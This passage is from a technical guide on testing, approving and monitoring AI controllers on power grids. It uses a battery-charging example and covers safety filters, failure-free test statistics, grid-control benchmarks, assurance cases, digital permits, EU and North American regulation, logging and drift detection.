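Delays use up the filter's margin. If a setpoint takes effect five minutes late, demand may have risen by 1.2 MW instead of 0.6 MW, on top of the 0.3 MW meter error:

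26 + 0.3 + 1.2 + 3 = 30.5 MW

Testers should also combine these conditions, because a heatwave can cause an outage, which can cut communications. Six conditions make 15 pairs, which a simulator can probably run overnight.

### Hardware in the loop

The next stage connects the real gateway, battery controller and relay to a simulated grid. The simulator sends them electrical signals as a substation would and reacts to their commands in real time. This can expose errors that do not appear in a pure simulation. For example, the AI might send "+3" to mean charging at 3 MW, while the battery controller treats positive numbers as discharging. CISA and its partners recommend testing for delays and for compatibility with existing equipment. They add that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling.

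Hardware tests also replace assumed response times with measured ones. The earlier handover temperature of 111°C assumed that the fallback stops the charging in four minutes. If the real equipment takes six, the transformer can heat by 6°C in that time, on top of 5°C between checks, so the handover has to come earlier:

120 − 5 − 6 = 109°C

### Testing the safety filter and fallback

A well-behaved AI rarely triggers its safeguards, so testing the whole system may barely exercise them. Testers should leave the AI out and send commands, including bad ones, directly to the filter. If the cap is 3 MW, useful test requests include 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 10 MW, and text in place of a number. Damare and colleagues tested their decision module this way, using a deliberately faulty controller.

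Testers should also check that each safeguard works when the one before it fails. They can give the filter a false transformer rating of 40 MW and check that the relay still disconnects the batteries. They can also shut the filter down and check that charging stops. The hardest test for the fallback starts with the transformer at the handover temperature and heating as fast as it can.

### Shadow mode

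In shadow mode the AI receives live data, and the owner records its outputs without acting on them. The AI needs no write authority for this. Live data bring problems that stored data often lack, such as readings that arrive out of order. Staff can also compare the AI's requests with what the existing program did. If the AI requested 10 MW on an evening when the program charged at 3 MW, an engineer should find out why.

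*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists six attributes that a tool needs before control-room staff will accept it, including accuracy, enough maintainability to run around the clock, and a way for staff to take manual control. Shadow mode can test accuracy and availability at low risk, but it cannot test manual takeover, because the AI controls nothing. The paper also notes that some high-impact tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in their career. A three-month shadow period will probably miss such events, so the simulations have to cover them.

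### A small live trial

The live trial gives the AI control of real batteries with charging capped at 2 MW. An engineer should be present at first, and the trial should stop if the transformer's load differs from the prediction by more than the 1 MW margin.

On a typical evening the filter permits 3 MW, so with a 2 MW cap it never has to intervene. A trouble-free trial is therefore no evidence that the filter works. The owner can test the filter safely at 3 a.m., when the district draws 14 MW. An engineer lifts the 2 MW cap for ten minutes, tells the filter that the transformer is rated at 18 MW and requests 5 MW of charging. The filter should reduce this to 3 MW:

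18 MW − 14 MW − 1 MW = 3 MW

If the filter does nothing, the transformer carries only 19 MW. If the engineer forgets to restore the true rating, the batteries just charge less than they could.

### How much failure-free testing proves

People who decide whether to extend the AI's authority need to know how much a clean record is worth. Suppose the AI fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

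(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is why 300 clean tests were needed earlier to support a failure rate below 1 in 100. The same rule works for hours of operation. A clean 30-day trial lasts 720 hours, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 720, or one failure every 240 hours. An AI that fails every ten days on average could therefore pass the trial.

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 grades continuously operating safety functions by their dangerous failures per hour, and one per million hours separates its lowest level from the next. Supporting that figure by testing alone takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure:

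3,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours a year = 342 years for one unit

If one failure occurs during testing, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n and the required time to 4.7 million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems, and that everyday assurance techniques do not scale to that level.

Independent protection reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the relay on the battery breaker misses one dangerous command in 100 and fails independently of the AI. The AI and its filter can then let through at most one dangerous command every 10,000 hours. Showing that they meet this limit takes 30,000 hours of testing in which no dangerous command gets through, or 3.4 years for one unit. This calculation does not apply if the relay and the filter contain the same wrong rating.

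### When simulations and fleets help

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time covers three million hours in 125 days, and 342 sites could gather the same number in a year. These hours count in full only if they are independent and represent the conditions the AI will meet.

Setpoints on the same evening share the same weather, prices and battery level, so it is fairer to count evenings than setpoints when judging a shadow period. If a 90-day period has no failures, counting evenings puts the failure rate below 3.3% per evening. Treating its 25,920 setpoints as independent would put the rate below about 0.01% per setpoint, which overstates the evidence. If all 90 evenings were mild, they provide little evidence about a heatwave.

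Fleets have the same weakness because every site runs the same software, with the same flaws. A fault that appears only above 40°C could affect every site in a region on the same afternoon, after years without a failure at any of them. Adding sites in other climates would help more than adding nearby ones.

The main concern with simulation is what the simulator leaves out. If a real meter freezes for five hours a year but the simulated one never does, even a billion simulated hours would provide no evidence about how the AI acts during a freeze.

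The owner can reduce the amount of simulation needed by concentrating on dangerous conditions. If an overload is possible only during two hours each evening, simulating 250,000 of those hours is as useful as simulating three million hours spread evenly across the day. This works only if the owner is right that the rest of the day is safe.

### Evaluations of learning controllers

Between 2019 and 2023, a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network challenged AI controllers to keep a simulated grid running. Later entrants adopted practices from early winners, such as acting only when a line approaches its limit. Several programs that used expert rules and no reinforcement learning finished in the top three. The competitions used Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the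 simulator's test grids range from 5 to 118 substations and that some include maintenance and an opponent that disconnects lines.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained a controller that searches through possible sequences of switching actions before choosing one. It kept the 14-node grid running for an average of 98.43% of a 28-day test, compared with 10.5% when nobody intervened. This figure averages the best scores from four training runs, so a typical version of the controller would probably do somewhat worse. The average also doesn't show how often the grid collapsed. It could mean, for example, that about 3% of the tests ended in a blackout halfway through.

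Results on larger grids are much worse. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to build *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tests, and measured how much of a month each controller kept the grid running. The table gives results for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning method, and for the best learning method combined with simple operator rules. One such rule is to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity.

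| Simulated grid | PPO alone | Best method with operator rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and unexpected outages | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 19% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, unexpected outages and batteries | 4% | 28% |

These were standard methods given at most 48 hours of computing, so specialised controllers may do better. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), a new method clearly beat PPO on the largest of three test grids, but an existing specialised controller lasted even longer.

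An owner cannot assume that a controller is safer because its developers trained it with safety constraints. Marchesini and colleagues found that constrained controllers overloaded lines on the 14-substation grid more severely than unconstrained ones did, perhaps because the constrained controllers struggled to learn the task at all. Pan and colleagues found that constraints sharply reduced overloads in a different task.

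Good scores in the simulator still leave some risks untested. Marchesini and colleagues note that real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes and that the simulator uses synthetic data. They also want future tests to check systematically whether the grid could withstand the loss of any single component, instead of relying on random outages. With random outages, a controller can score well on survival while leaving the grid dependent on a line that happened not to fail.

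### Evaluations of language-model agents

Agents based on language models do well on small, well-defined tasks. Trashchenkov tested three on 41 kinds of power-engineering problem, such as setting relays and scheduling microgrids. On newly generated cases, the two strongest produced acceptable answers to all 41. Smaller models made serious errors, including a fault current a thousand times too low and schedules that broke battery limits. The problems involved only a few nodes or short periods. With only 41 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% even after a perfect score.

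Simulation tools make a large difference to how well AI agents solve grid problems. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave agents grid cases in which the power flow calculation, which works out voltages and flows, had no solution because reactive power was short. The agents could adjust generator voltages, transformers and a few other devices in up to ten steps. On 46 cases from an 89-node grid, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% without tools and 100% with them, while Claude Opus 5 went from 47.8% to 100%.

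However, a case could count as "solved" with voltages outside their normal limits, and every case had a known solution. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination of model and case only once, so the results do not show how much the answers vary between runs. One of the tools tested possible actions and ranked them. The study did not compare the language models with a simple program that always took the top-ranked action, so it is unclear how much the models added.

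Other tasks were harder. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the 20 worst of 1,035 possible double line outages on a 39-node grid, and allowed them to check 80. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst on average. A simple program that checked the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%, and random choice found 8%. The agents could also adjust generation to reduce the overloads, but none of the language models tried. The test covered line loading but not voltage.

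*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports on GridDebugAgent, which tries to repair grids that violate their limits. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut total violations from 497 to 237. Its success rate fell from 61.5% on 14-node grids to 46.2% on 30-node grids and 23.1% on 57-node grids, partly because it ran out of steps on larger grids. The evaluation recalculated the grid after the agent had finished and did not rely on the agent's own account, which is good practice for any acceptance test.

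Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the newest agents can do. They still suggest that an advisory agent should beat a simple program on the owner's own grid, and that testers should run each case several times. Testers should also count what Mylonas and colleagues call false-safe conclusions, in which an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without a valid calculation.

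### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a stated range, so within that range the 3 ÷ n rule no longer applies. Suppose a neural network with a single neuron sets the batteries' charging power c from the district's demand d:

c = max(0, 0.9 × (30 − d))

For any demand d between 20 and 30 MW, the transformer then carries d + 0.9 × (30 − d) = 27 + 0.1d. This load rises with demand, so its maximum is 30 MW, when demand is 30 MW. This proves that the limit holds for every demand in the range, including values nobody tested.

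The proof assumes the meter is correct. If it reads 1 MW low, the network charges too much, and at a true demand of 30 MW the transformer carries 30.9 MW. Kroll and Berzins warn more generally that even strong guarantees of this kind rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may change.

Larger networks are harder to verify. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so 100 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Verification programs rule out most of these without checking each one, often by treating the search for the worst input as an optimisation problem. The computing time can still rise steeply as the network grows.

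In power systems, researchers have applied these methods mainly to neural networks that approximate the power flow calculation or optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest dispatch within the grid's limits. The proofs establish the network's largest possible error, or the most it can violate a limit, for any demand in the range. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) aims to improve these worst-case guarantees during training. Published proofs cover standard test grids with up to several hundred nodes.

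A proven worst case may still be unacceptable. If a proof shows that a neural network can overload a line by at most 15%, the owner still has to prevent that overload. These proofs also cover only a single calculation, while a controller's decisions affect one another over hours. For example, it may have emptied the batteries by the time a heatwave peaks. Large language models are far too large for these methods. The battery filter does only one subtraction, so it can be verified completely, provided that other tests confirm the meter reading and the transformer's rating.

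## Approving operation and assigning responsibility

After the battery controller passes its tests, someone still has to decide whether it may run, on what terms, and who is responsible for it. The test results cover separate things, such as the filter's arithmetic, the relay's response and a month of charging at 2 MW. An assurance case uses these results to support a single claim that a reviewer can accept or reject.

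### An assurance case for the batteries

Suppose the 2 MW trial has ended and the project team wants to raise the cap to 10 MW, relying on the filter to limit power to what the transformer can take at any moment. A short assurance case could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next 12 months, battery charging at this substation will not take the transformer above 30 MW |
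| Assumptions | The true rating is 30 MW; the demand meter is accurate to 0.3 MW; demand rises by at most 0.6 MW between setpoints |
| Evidence | Proof of the filter's subtraction; meter calibration; a year of demand records; hardware tests of the gateway; a trip test of the relay as backup |
| Known doubt | No evening during the trial was hotter than 35°C |

With the filter's 1 MW margin and the largest errors these assumptions allow, the highest possible load is:

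30 − 1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 29.9 MW

The calculation does not include the AI, so the claim holds whatever the AI requests, provided the filter works and the assumptions are true. Evidence that the AI trades well therefore belongs in the business case, and reviewers should spend most of their time on the meter, the rating and the filter. For nuclear sites, the British safety consultancy Adelard similarly advises engineers to consider the whole system around an AI before they analyse the hazards of the AI itself (*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, 2026).

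Two of the assumptions may not hold on hot evenings, because air conditioners might push demand up by more than 0.6 MW in five minutes and a hot transformer can carry less. The reviewer could wait for a heatwave and collect more evidence, or accept the risk. It would be cheaper to narrow the claim and prohibit the batteries from charging above 35°C. This gives up revenue on a few evenings a year but replaces the doubt with a limit that equipment can enforce.

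People who write assurance cases usually want approval, so they may list only the evidence in favour. Requiring them to state at least one doubt helps a little, but requiring someone outside the team to look for others helps more.

### Enforcing the release gate

A signed document cannot stop an unapproved model from sending setpoints, so the release gate has to exist in the equipment as well. For the batteries, the approver could issue a digital permit, and the battery gateway would accept setpoints only while the permit was valid. The permit would contain:

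- a fingerprint of the model and its settings, which is a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them
- the identity of this substation's gateway
- the operating envelope, including the 10 MW cap, the filter's settings and the 35°C limit
- an end date 12 months away

The approver signs the permit with a cryptographic key that neither the project team nor the AI can use. If the vendor retrains the model, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the gateway switches the batteries to the conventional charging program. If an engineer copies the model and permit to another substation, the gateway there rejects them.

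Some changes do not show up in the software. If a crew replaces the transformer with a smaller one, the gateway cannot detect the change, so the work order for the replacement should include cancelling the permit.

The gateway must also be able to reliably identify which model is running. If the model runs on the owner's computer, a separate program can calculate its fingerprint. If it runs on a vendor's servers, the owner may see only a version name, and the vendor might change the model without changing the name. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a vendor's update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the configuration record that US utilities keep, so their change process may never detect it. An owner who cannot lock the version should not give that model write authority unless the safety claim holds for any request the model could send, as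 the claim for the batteries does.

Under strict expiry, an urgent security patch would invalidate the permit and turn the AI off until someone had retested it. For the batteries, this would lose some revenue. If staff can no longer comfortably run a system by hand, its owner should agree on a shorter set of retests before the first emergency.

### Who should approve

The project team knows the system best, but its deadline may push it to approve the system too soon. FirstEnergy's computer staff showed the danger of letting a team judge its own work in 2003, when they considered their repair finished without checking with the control room. The team can reasonably approve a day-ahead forecasting system if other people review the forecasts before using them.

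For the batteries, the approver should be an engineer from outside the project's budget and chain of command. Similarly, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), from Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, advises companies to include "robust independent challenge" in their governance, through the board or effective management, in proportion to the risk.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a more detailed division of responsibility. The code covers developers of general-purpose AI, so utilities have no duty to follow it, but the paper compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. The code separates risk ownership, oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance. At a utility, the manager of the batteries could own the risk, a board committee could oversee it, safety engineers could advise and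 monitor, and a separate reviewer could provide assurance. That reviewer should not be an engineer who helped design the filter.

An internal reviewer works for the company, so an executive who wants the revenue may overrule them. Giving the reviewer sole control of the signing key makes it harder to overrule them quietly.

An outside body is more independent and may have seen the same product fail elsewhere, but it knows less about the site, takes longer and may depend on the owner for its fees. Using one makes most sense for an AI that can switch transmission lines, or for the first installation of a new kind of system. EU law will seldom require it, because under the AI Act providers of high-risk infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance. Accordingly, the Act's new list of specialisms for outside assessors has codes for biometric systems but none for stand-alone infrastructure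 systems.

### EPRI's AI System Risk File

EPRI's *SAFERai.power*, the risk framework that supplied the four autonomy levels, also includes a standard evidence file, the AI System Risk File, for each significant use of AI. The file covers the system's purpose, the origin of its data, its capabilities and limitations, its autonomy and human oversight, test results, conditions of deployment, monitoring, incidents, and the events that should trigger a new assessment.

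EPRI separates the vendor's evidence from evidence about the local installation, because a sound product can still be unsafe at a particular site. The vendor's part covers the product's version, intended purpose, limitations, validation and support. The utility's part covers permissions, connections, procedures, training, oversight, monitoring and incident response. For the batteries, the two parts might contain the following.

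| Subject | From the vendor | From the asset owner |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.2 is the tested release | The installed fingerprint matches version 4.2 |
| Performance | Profits at 40 other sites | Replay and shadow results for this district |
| Limits | No tests above 40°C | Charging stops above 35°C |
| Access | Needs to send one number every five minutes | The AI's account can write only the setpoint |
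| Connection | Positive numbers mean charging | The battery controller reads them the same way |
| People | A training course | Every shift has practised stopping the AI |

Good results from 40 sites would not reveal a reversed sign at this one. Only the owner or its contractor can find that out.

A companion registry will record who owns each AI, what it depends on, its permissions and whether it has approval. This would help an owner find every system affected by a vendor's defect. A registry cannot block a command, however, so the gateway still has to check the permit.

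The file is still an outline. EPRI plans pilot evaluations in months 7 to 12 of a two-year programme and the first full version of the framework in months 13 to 18. According to T&D World, the founding members include NERC, several grid operators and large utilities, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NERC's membership does not make the file compulsory. EPRI also intends to use language models to collect and draft evidence, and to leave consequential decisions to people. Reviewers should check these drafts carefully, because fluent writing may make it harder to notice that a test was never run.

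### What to demand from vendors

CISA and its partners warn that companies may find it difficult to produce a robust audit trail of an AI's decisions, even where regulations require one. An owner has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should ask then for:

- a fixed version, with notice of every update and the right to postpone it
- test results that include the failures and the conditions tested
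- known failure modes, and uses the vendor advises against
- a log of inputs, outputs and model version for each command, readable without the vendor's help
- access for the owner's testers, who need to be able to send bad data

EU law will support some of these demands. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets a company that turns another firm's AI into a high-risk system require that firm's cooperation. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It faces fines if it does not.

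A large exception removes this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A language-model company could put that prohibition in its terms of use, and a utility that built a fault agent on the model anyway would lose its right to the company's help. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on information and access. It is unclear how that rule applies to a supplier that has forbidden the use.

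Vendors sometimes have good reasons to refuse to share information about a model. The model is a commercial secret, and details of its weaknesses could help an attacker. An outside tester who signs a confidentiality agreement can often examine the material and report only the conclusions.

If the vendor still refuses, the owner's response should depend on which evidence is missing. The safety claim for the batteries does not rely on the AI, so missing evidence about the AI mainly puts revenue at risk. But if the vendor also supplies the filter and will not explain how the filter calculates the cap, the owner cannot support the safety claim and needs a different filter.

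Testing can replace some missing documents, though it may take years of failure-free operation. It cannot make up for secret updates, because the owner never knows when an update has made the test results out of date. If the safety claim depends on a product with such updates, the product should only advise, and the owner should compare it with the conventional program before paying for it.

Owners may withhold information too. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an owner need not tell an AI vendor that the government has designated the owner a critical entity. The owner can simply use its procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

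### Who does what at each stage

An integrator is the company that connects a vendor's product to the owner's equipment. The table proposes a division of work for the batteries, and the contracts should then specify that division in detail.

| Stage | Asset owner | Vendor | Integrator | Control-room operator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting authority | Traces the worst consequence and sets limits | States intended use and known failures | Lists every connection and account | Explains what a shift can supervise | Sets legal duties |
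| Testing | Writes pass criteria in advance | Supplies a fixed version | Tests units, delays and handovers | Practises stopping the AI | May offer a supervised test environment |
| Approval | Reviewer signs the permit; an executive accepts the remaining risk | Confirms the use matches its evidence | Confirms the settings match those tested | Confirms the procedures are workable | Usually no role on grids |
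| Operation | Maintains the limits and monitors the AI | Reports defects found at other sites | Repairs faulty connections | Watches the transformer and stops the AI if in doubt | Audits and investigates |
| Change | Decides whether to approve again | Announces updates before release | Retests what the change affects | Reports unusual behaviour | Checks the records |

The operator's duties are deliberately few. Holding a person responsible for setpoints that they have no time to judge would be unfair and would not protect the transformer. The owner should give the operator a duty only along with the time, information and controls to carry it out.

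Responsibility is easiest to lose when several organisations are involved. When two companies share the batteries, as in the earlier example, neither is responsible for the total load unless the transformer's owner sets a joint limit and names someone to maintain it. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) describe the same problem across a city in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes*. A traffic-signal system and a grid manager can each meet their obligations while their combined effect harms a resident, who has no single authority to hold accountable. They add that the AI Act does not specify how a vendor, a public agency and a contractor should share oversight of a system they all help to run.

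### What is binding and what is voluntary

| Document | Status | What it means for AI on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; infrastructure duties start on 2 December 2027 | Covers safety components only |
| European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI | Not binding | Explain which systems the Commission would count |
| North American reliability and cyber-security standards | Binding for the high-voltage grid | Cover access and configuration, not the quality of a model's decisions |
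| CISA and partners' principles | Voluntary | Cover AI in operational technology directly |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Good practice alongside binding licences | Covers governance, risk and staff competence |
| EPRI's AI System Risk File | Voluntary and unfinished | Lists the evidence to collect |
| UK nuclear site licence | Binding | Requires a safety case for the plant, including any AI that affects safety |

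### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk infrastructure systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in service before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by a public authority, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. A privately owned battery controller installed in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the duties.

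According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines treat an infrastructure system as high-risk only if it meets three conditions. The provider must intend it as a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of a service such as electricity supply, and the organisation using it must be a designated critical entity. The same product could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small utility that lacks this designation.

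It is hard to decide whether the battery AI is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. Systems used solely to optimise performance do not qualify unless their failure would endanger "health and safety". This exception does not mention property, so an AI that trades power and could ruin a transformer without hurting anyone might qualify under the first provision but be excluded by the second. A reliable filter and relay would strengthen the argument that the AI's failure endangers nothing.

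The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples for electricity. An AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. Systems that forecast demand or warn of coming outages are not high-risk. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalance because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. An owner should not use this classification for engineering purposes, since a bad forecast can still lead to an overload.

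The examples are also hard to reconcile. The Commission does not class one anomaly detector as high-risk, partly because an operator checks its findings. Yet Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the same draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines also treat linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting an agent into smaller parts would not avoid the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

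The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, has most of the duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider must manage the product's risks, document it in detail and declare that it conforms before it enters service. The deployer, usually the organisation using the system, has lighter duties, including competent human oversight. A utility can become a provider without meaning to if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. For example, a grid company that builds its own shutdown adviser on a commercial language model could take on all of a provider's duties.

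Some of the Act's public safeguards also do not apply to infrastructure. Butt and colleagues note that people affected by these systems have no right under the Act to an explanation of a decision, and public bodies need not assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. Providers register the systems nationally rather than in the EU database.

Providers who want to prepare have few standards to follow. A system that complies with an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Only one such standard, on quality management, was available by 21 October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept up to date by the European Parliament's research service. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

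### North American standards

NERC writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cyber-security, including who may access a system and how a company controls changes to it. Energy Central notes that almost all of these standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. An AI with access to a covered system has to meet the same access and change rules as other software, but no CIP rule requires it to reach a set level of accuracy or pass a test for bad decisions.

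The standards also leave out many systems. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that coverage depends on whether a system can affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A day-ahead forecaster would normally not be covered, even if it strongly influences the next day's schedule. In a January roadmap, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the two stricter tiers of CIP coverage.

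Recent changes have not filled the gap on models. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 updated standards on virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run several separate systems. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that FERC also approved new password and intrusion-detection rules for the lowest tier. These rules could make it harder for an intruder to misuse an AI's account, but would not stop the AI itself from charging at the evening peak.

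Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026) reports that FERC's 2026 audits found AI tools with capabilities that companies' existing reviews had not assessed. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells services in this field, interprets this as a warning about change control. For example, a company that approved access for a tool that could only summarise alarms should review that approval if an update lets the tool send commands.

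The battery example would probably fall outside all of this, because a district transformer is part of local distribution, which US states regulate. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), no state utility commission had addressed operational AI by August 2026, though Arizona's had opened an inquiry. The article leaves open whether a reliability violation caused by an AI carries the same penalties as one caused by a person. An owner would be wise to assume the same penalties apply.

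Regulators have moved much faster on AI as a consumer of electricity. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year (POWER, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). By mid-October the proposed rules needed only approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). They would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above.

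### Britain and the nuclear comparison

Ofgem's AI guidance, now in its second edition, creates no new duties. Ofgem considers its existing rules adequate for AI, and energy companies must still meet their licence conditions and other laws, such as those on health and safety. Ofgem expects clear accountability throughout an AI system's life, including in the supply chain, and offers a regulatory lab where companies can discuss novel or high-impact uses. It also says in the guidance that AI systems cannot be fully tested or explained. This is true of large models, but engineers can formally verify some small networks. Ofgem planned to ask for views on AI assurance in summer 2026, so its expectations may become more specific.

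British nuclear regulation is stricter because an outside body can withhold permission. A licensed site must have a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require its consent before a plant modification moves from one stage to the next. Requiring the same for every 10 MW battery would overwhelm a grid regulator and delay useful projects for little benefit. It is easier to justify for an AI that can reconfigure a national transmission network, where one error could cut off power to millions of people.

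Adelard wrote its 2026 report for ONR, and its recommendations are not yet regulatory policy. Adelard assumes that nuclear operators will use models that finish learning before deployment. A model that keeps learning in service would need evidence that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Grid companies could also rule out learning in service without losing much. The battery AI can still learn from last summer's prices, as long as it is retrained offline and the new version needs a new permit.

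## Monitoring the AI and controlling changes

The approval for the batteries depends on the transformer's rating, the demand meter's accuracy and how fast demand rises. Any of these can change after the reviewer signs the permit. Monitoring should show the asset owner when an assumption fails or the AI's behaviour changes, and change control determines which tests to repeat.

### Four things to watch

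The owner needs to watch the AI's inputs, its outputs, the physical result and the monitoring system itself.

| What to watch | A fault this can reveal | A fault this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The demand reading has stayed at 14 MW since 3 a.m. | The grid's layout has changed but the readings look normal |
| Outputs | The AI requests 10 MW of charging every evening | A sensible-looking request based on a false reading |
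| Physical result | The transformer is hotter than its load explains | A bad request that the filter cut to a safe level |
| Monitoring system | The drift detector stopped at noon | A kind of fault that nobody designed the detector to find |

Input checks are the easiest to automate, but they can miss changes in how the grid is connected. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) describes this problem in models that approximate the power flow calculation. When a line goes out of service, the correct answer changes even if the model's inputs look the same. In the battery example, a crew might connect a neighbouring feeder with 6 MW of demand to the transformer. If the demand meter doesn't cover that feeder, the AI and its filter still receive a reading of 26 MW while the transformer carries 32 MW.

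Physical measurements can mislead too, because good conditions hide wear. In *Meets Expectations*, Borth, Tiemann and Barbini describe an automated vehicle whose camera lens degrades just as the season brings better weather. The vehicle detects pedestrians as well as before until the weather worsens. *Meets Expectations* therefore compares performance with what the current conditions should allow. Similarly, if a transformer's cooling fan fails in October, the transformer may not overheat until summer. But an engineer who knows that it normally reaches 70°C at the current load and air temperature would notice a reading of 82°C, even though that is well below the 120°C limit.

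The monitoring system needs its own alarm because it can fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. The monitor can simply send a signal every minute to a separate device in the control room, which sounds an alarm if the signals stop. The signals show that the monitor is running, but not that it can still detect a fault.

These checks cover one installation. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports that there is no widely adopted way to monitor how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure as a whole, for example when many companies depend on one vendor. RAND Europe is developing a framework for this with the UK's AI Security Institute.

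### What to log

After an incident, investigators need to establish what the AI received, what it requested and what happened next. One record for the batteries could look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 19:05:00, the battery AI's own account |
| Versions | Fingerprints of the model, its settings and the filter |
| Inputs | Demand 26.0 MW, measured at 19:04:58; price; battery level |
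| Request | Charge at 10 MW |
| Filter action | Cut to 3 MW because of the transformer's rating |
| Command and confirmation | 3 MW sent; batteries confirmed at 19:05:04 |
| Physical result | Transformer at 29.0 MW and 96°C |
| Human response | Operator opened the alert at 19:06 and left the setting unchanged |

If the log held only the final command of 3 MW, nobody could tell that the AI had asked for more than three times as much. The log should also store the inputs as the AI received them, because staff may later correct errors in the main archive. All the devices need synchronised clocks. If the AI's clock runs two minutes slow, a command can appear to come before the reading that prompted it.

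*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends recording the data versions, code, software versions and random seed for each run. The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so anyone with the same seed and software can usually repeat the run. Repeating a run this way often doesn't work for a language-model agent on a vendor's servers, so the owner should keep the full instructions, every document the agent retrieved, every tool it used and every answer it gave.

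Storage is rarely a good reason to leave anything out of the log. At 2 kilobytes a record, 288 records a day come to about 210 megabytes a year. The AI's account should not be able to edit or delete the records. A good test of the log is to pick an old decision at random and ask an engineer to reconstruct it without the vendor's help.

### Detecting drift with a cumulative sum

A forecaster can become less accurate without ever making a strikingly large error. A cumulative-sum test detects this by adding up small errors in the same direction. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the rule for an upward shift:

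Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + eₙ − k), with an alarm when Sₙ > h

Here eₙ is the latest error, Sₙ is the running total, k is the allowance and h is the alarm threshold. Subtracting the allowance makes the total fall when the errors are just noise. The total never goes below zero, so a long accurate period cannot offset later errors. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects downward shifts.

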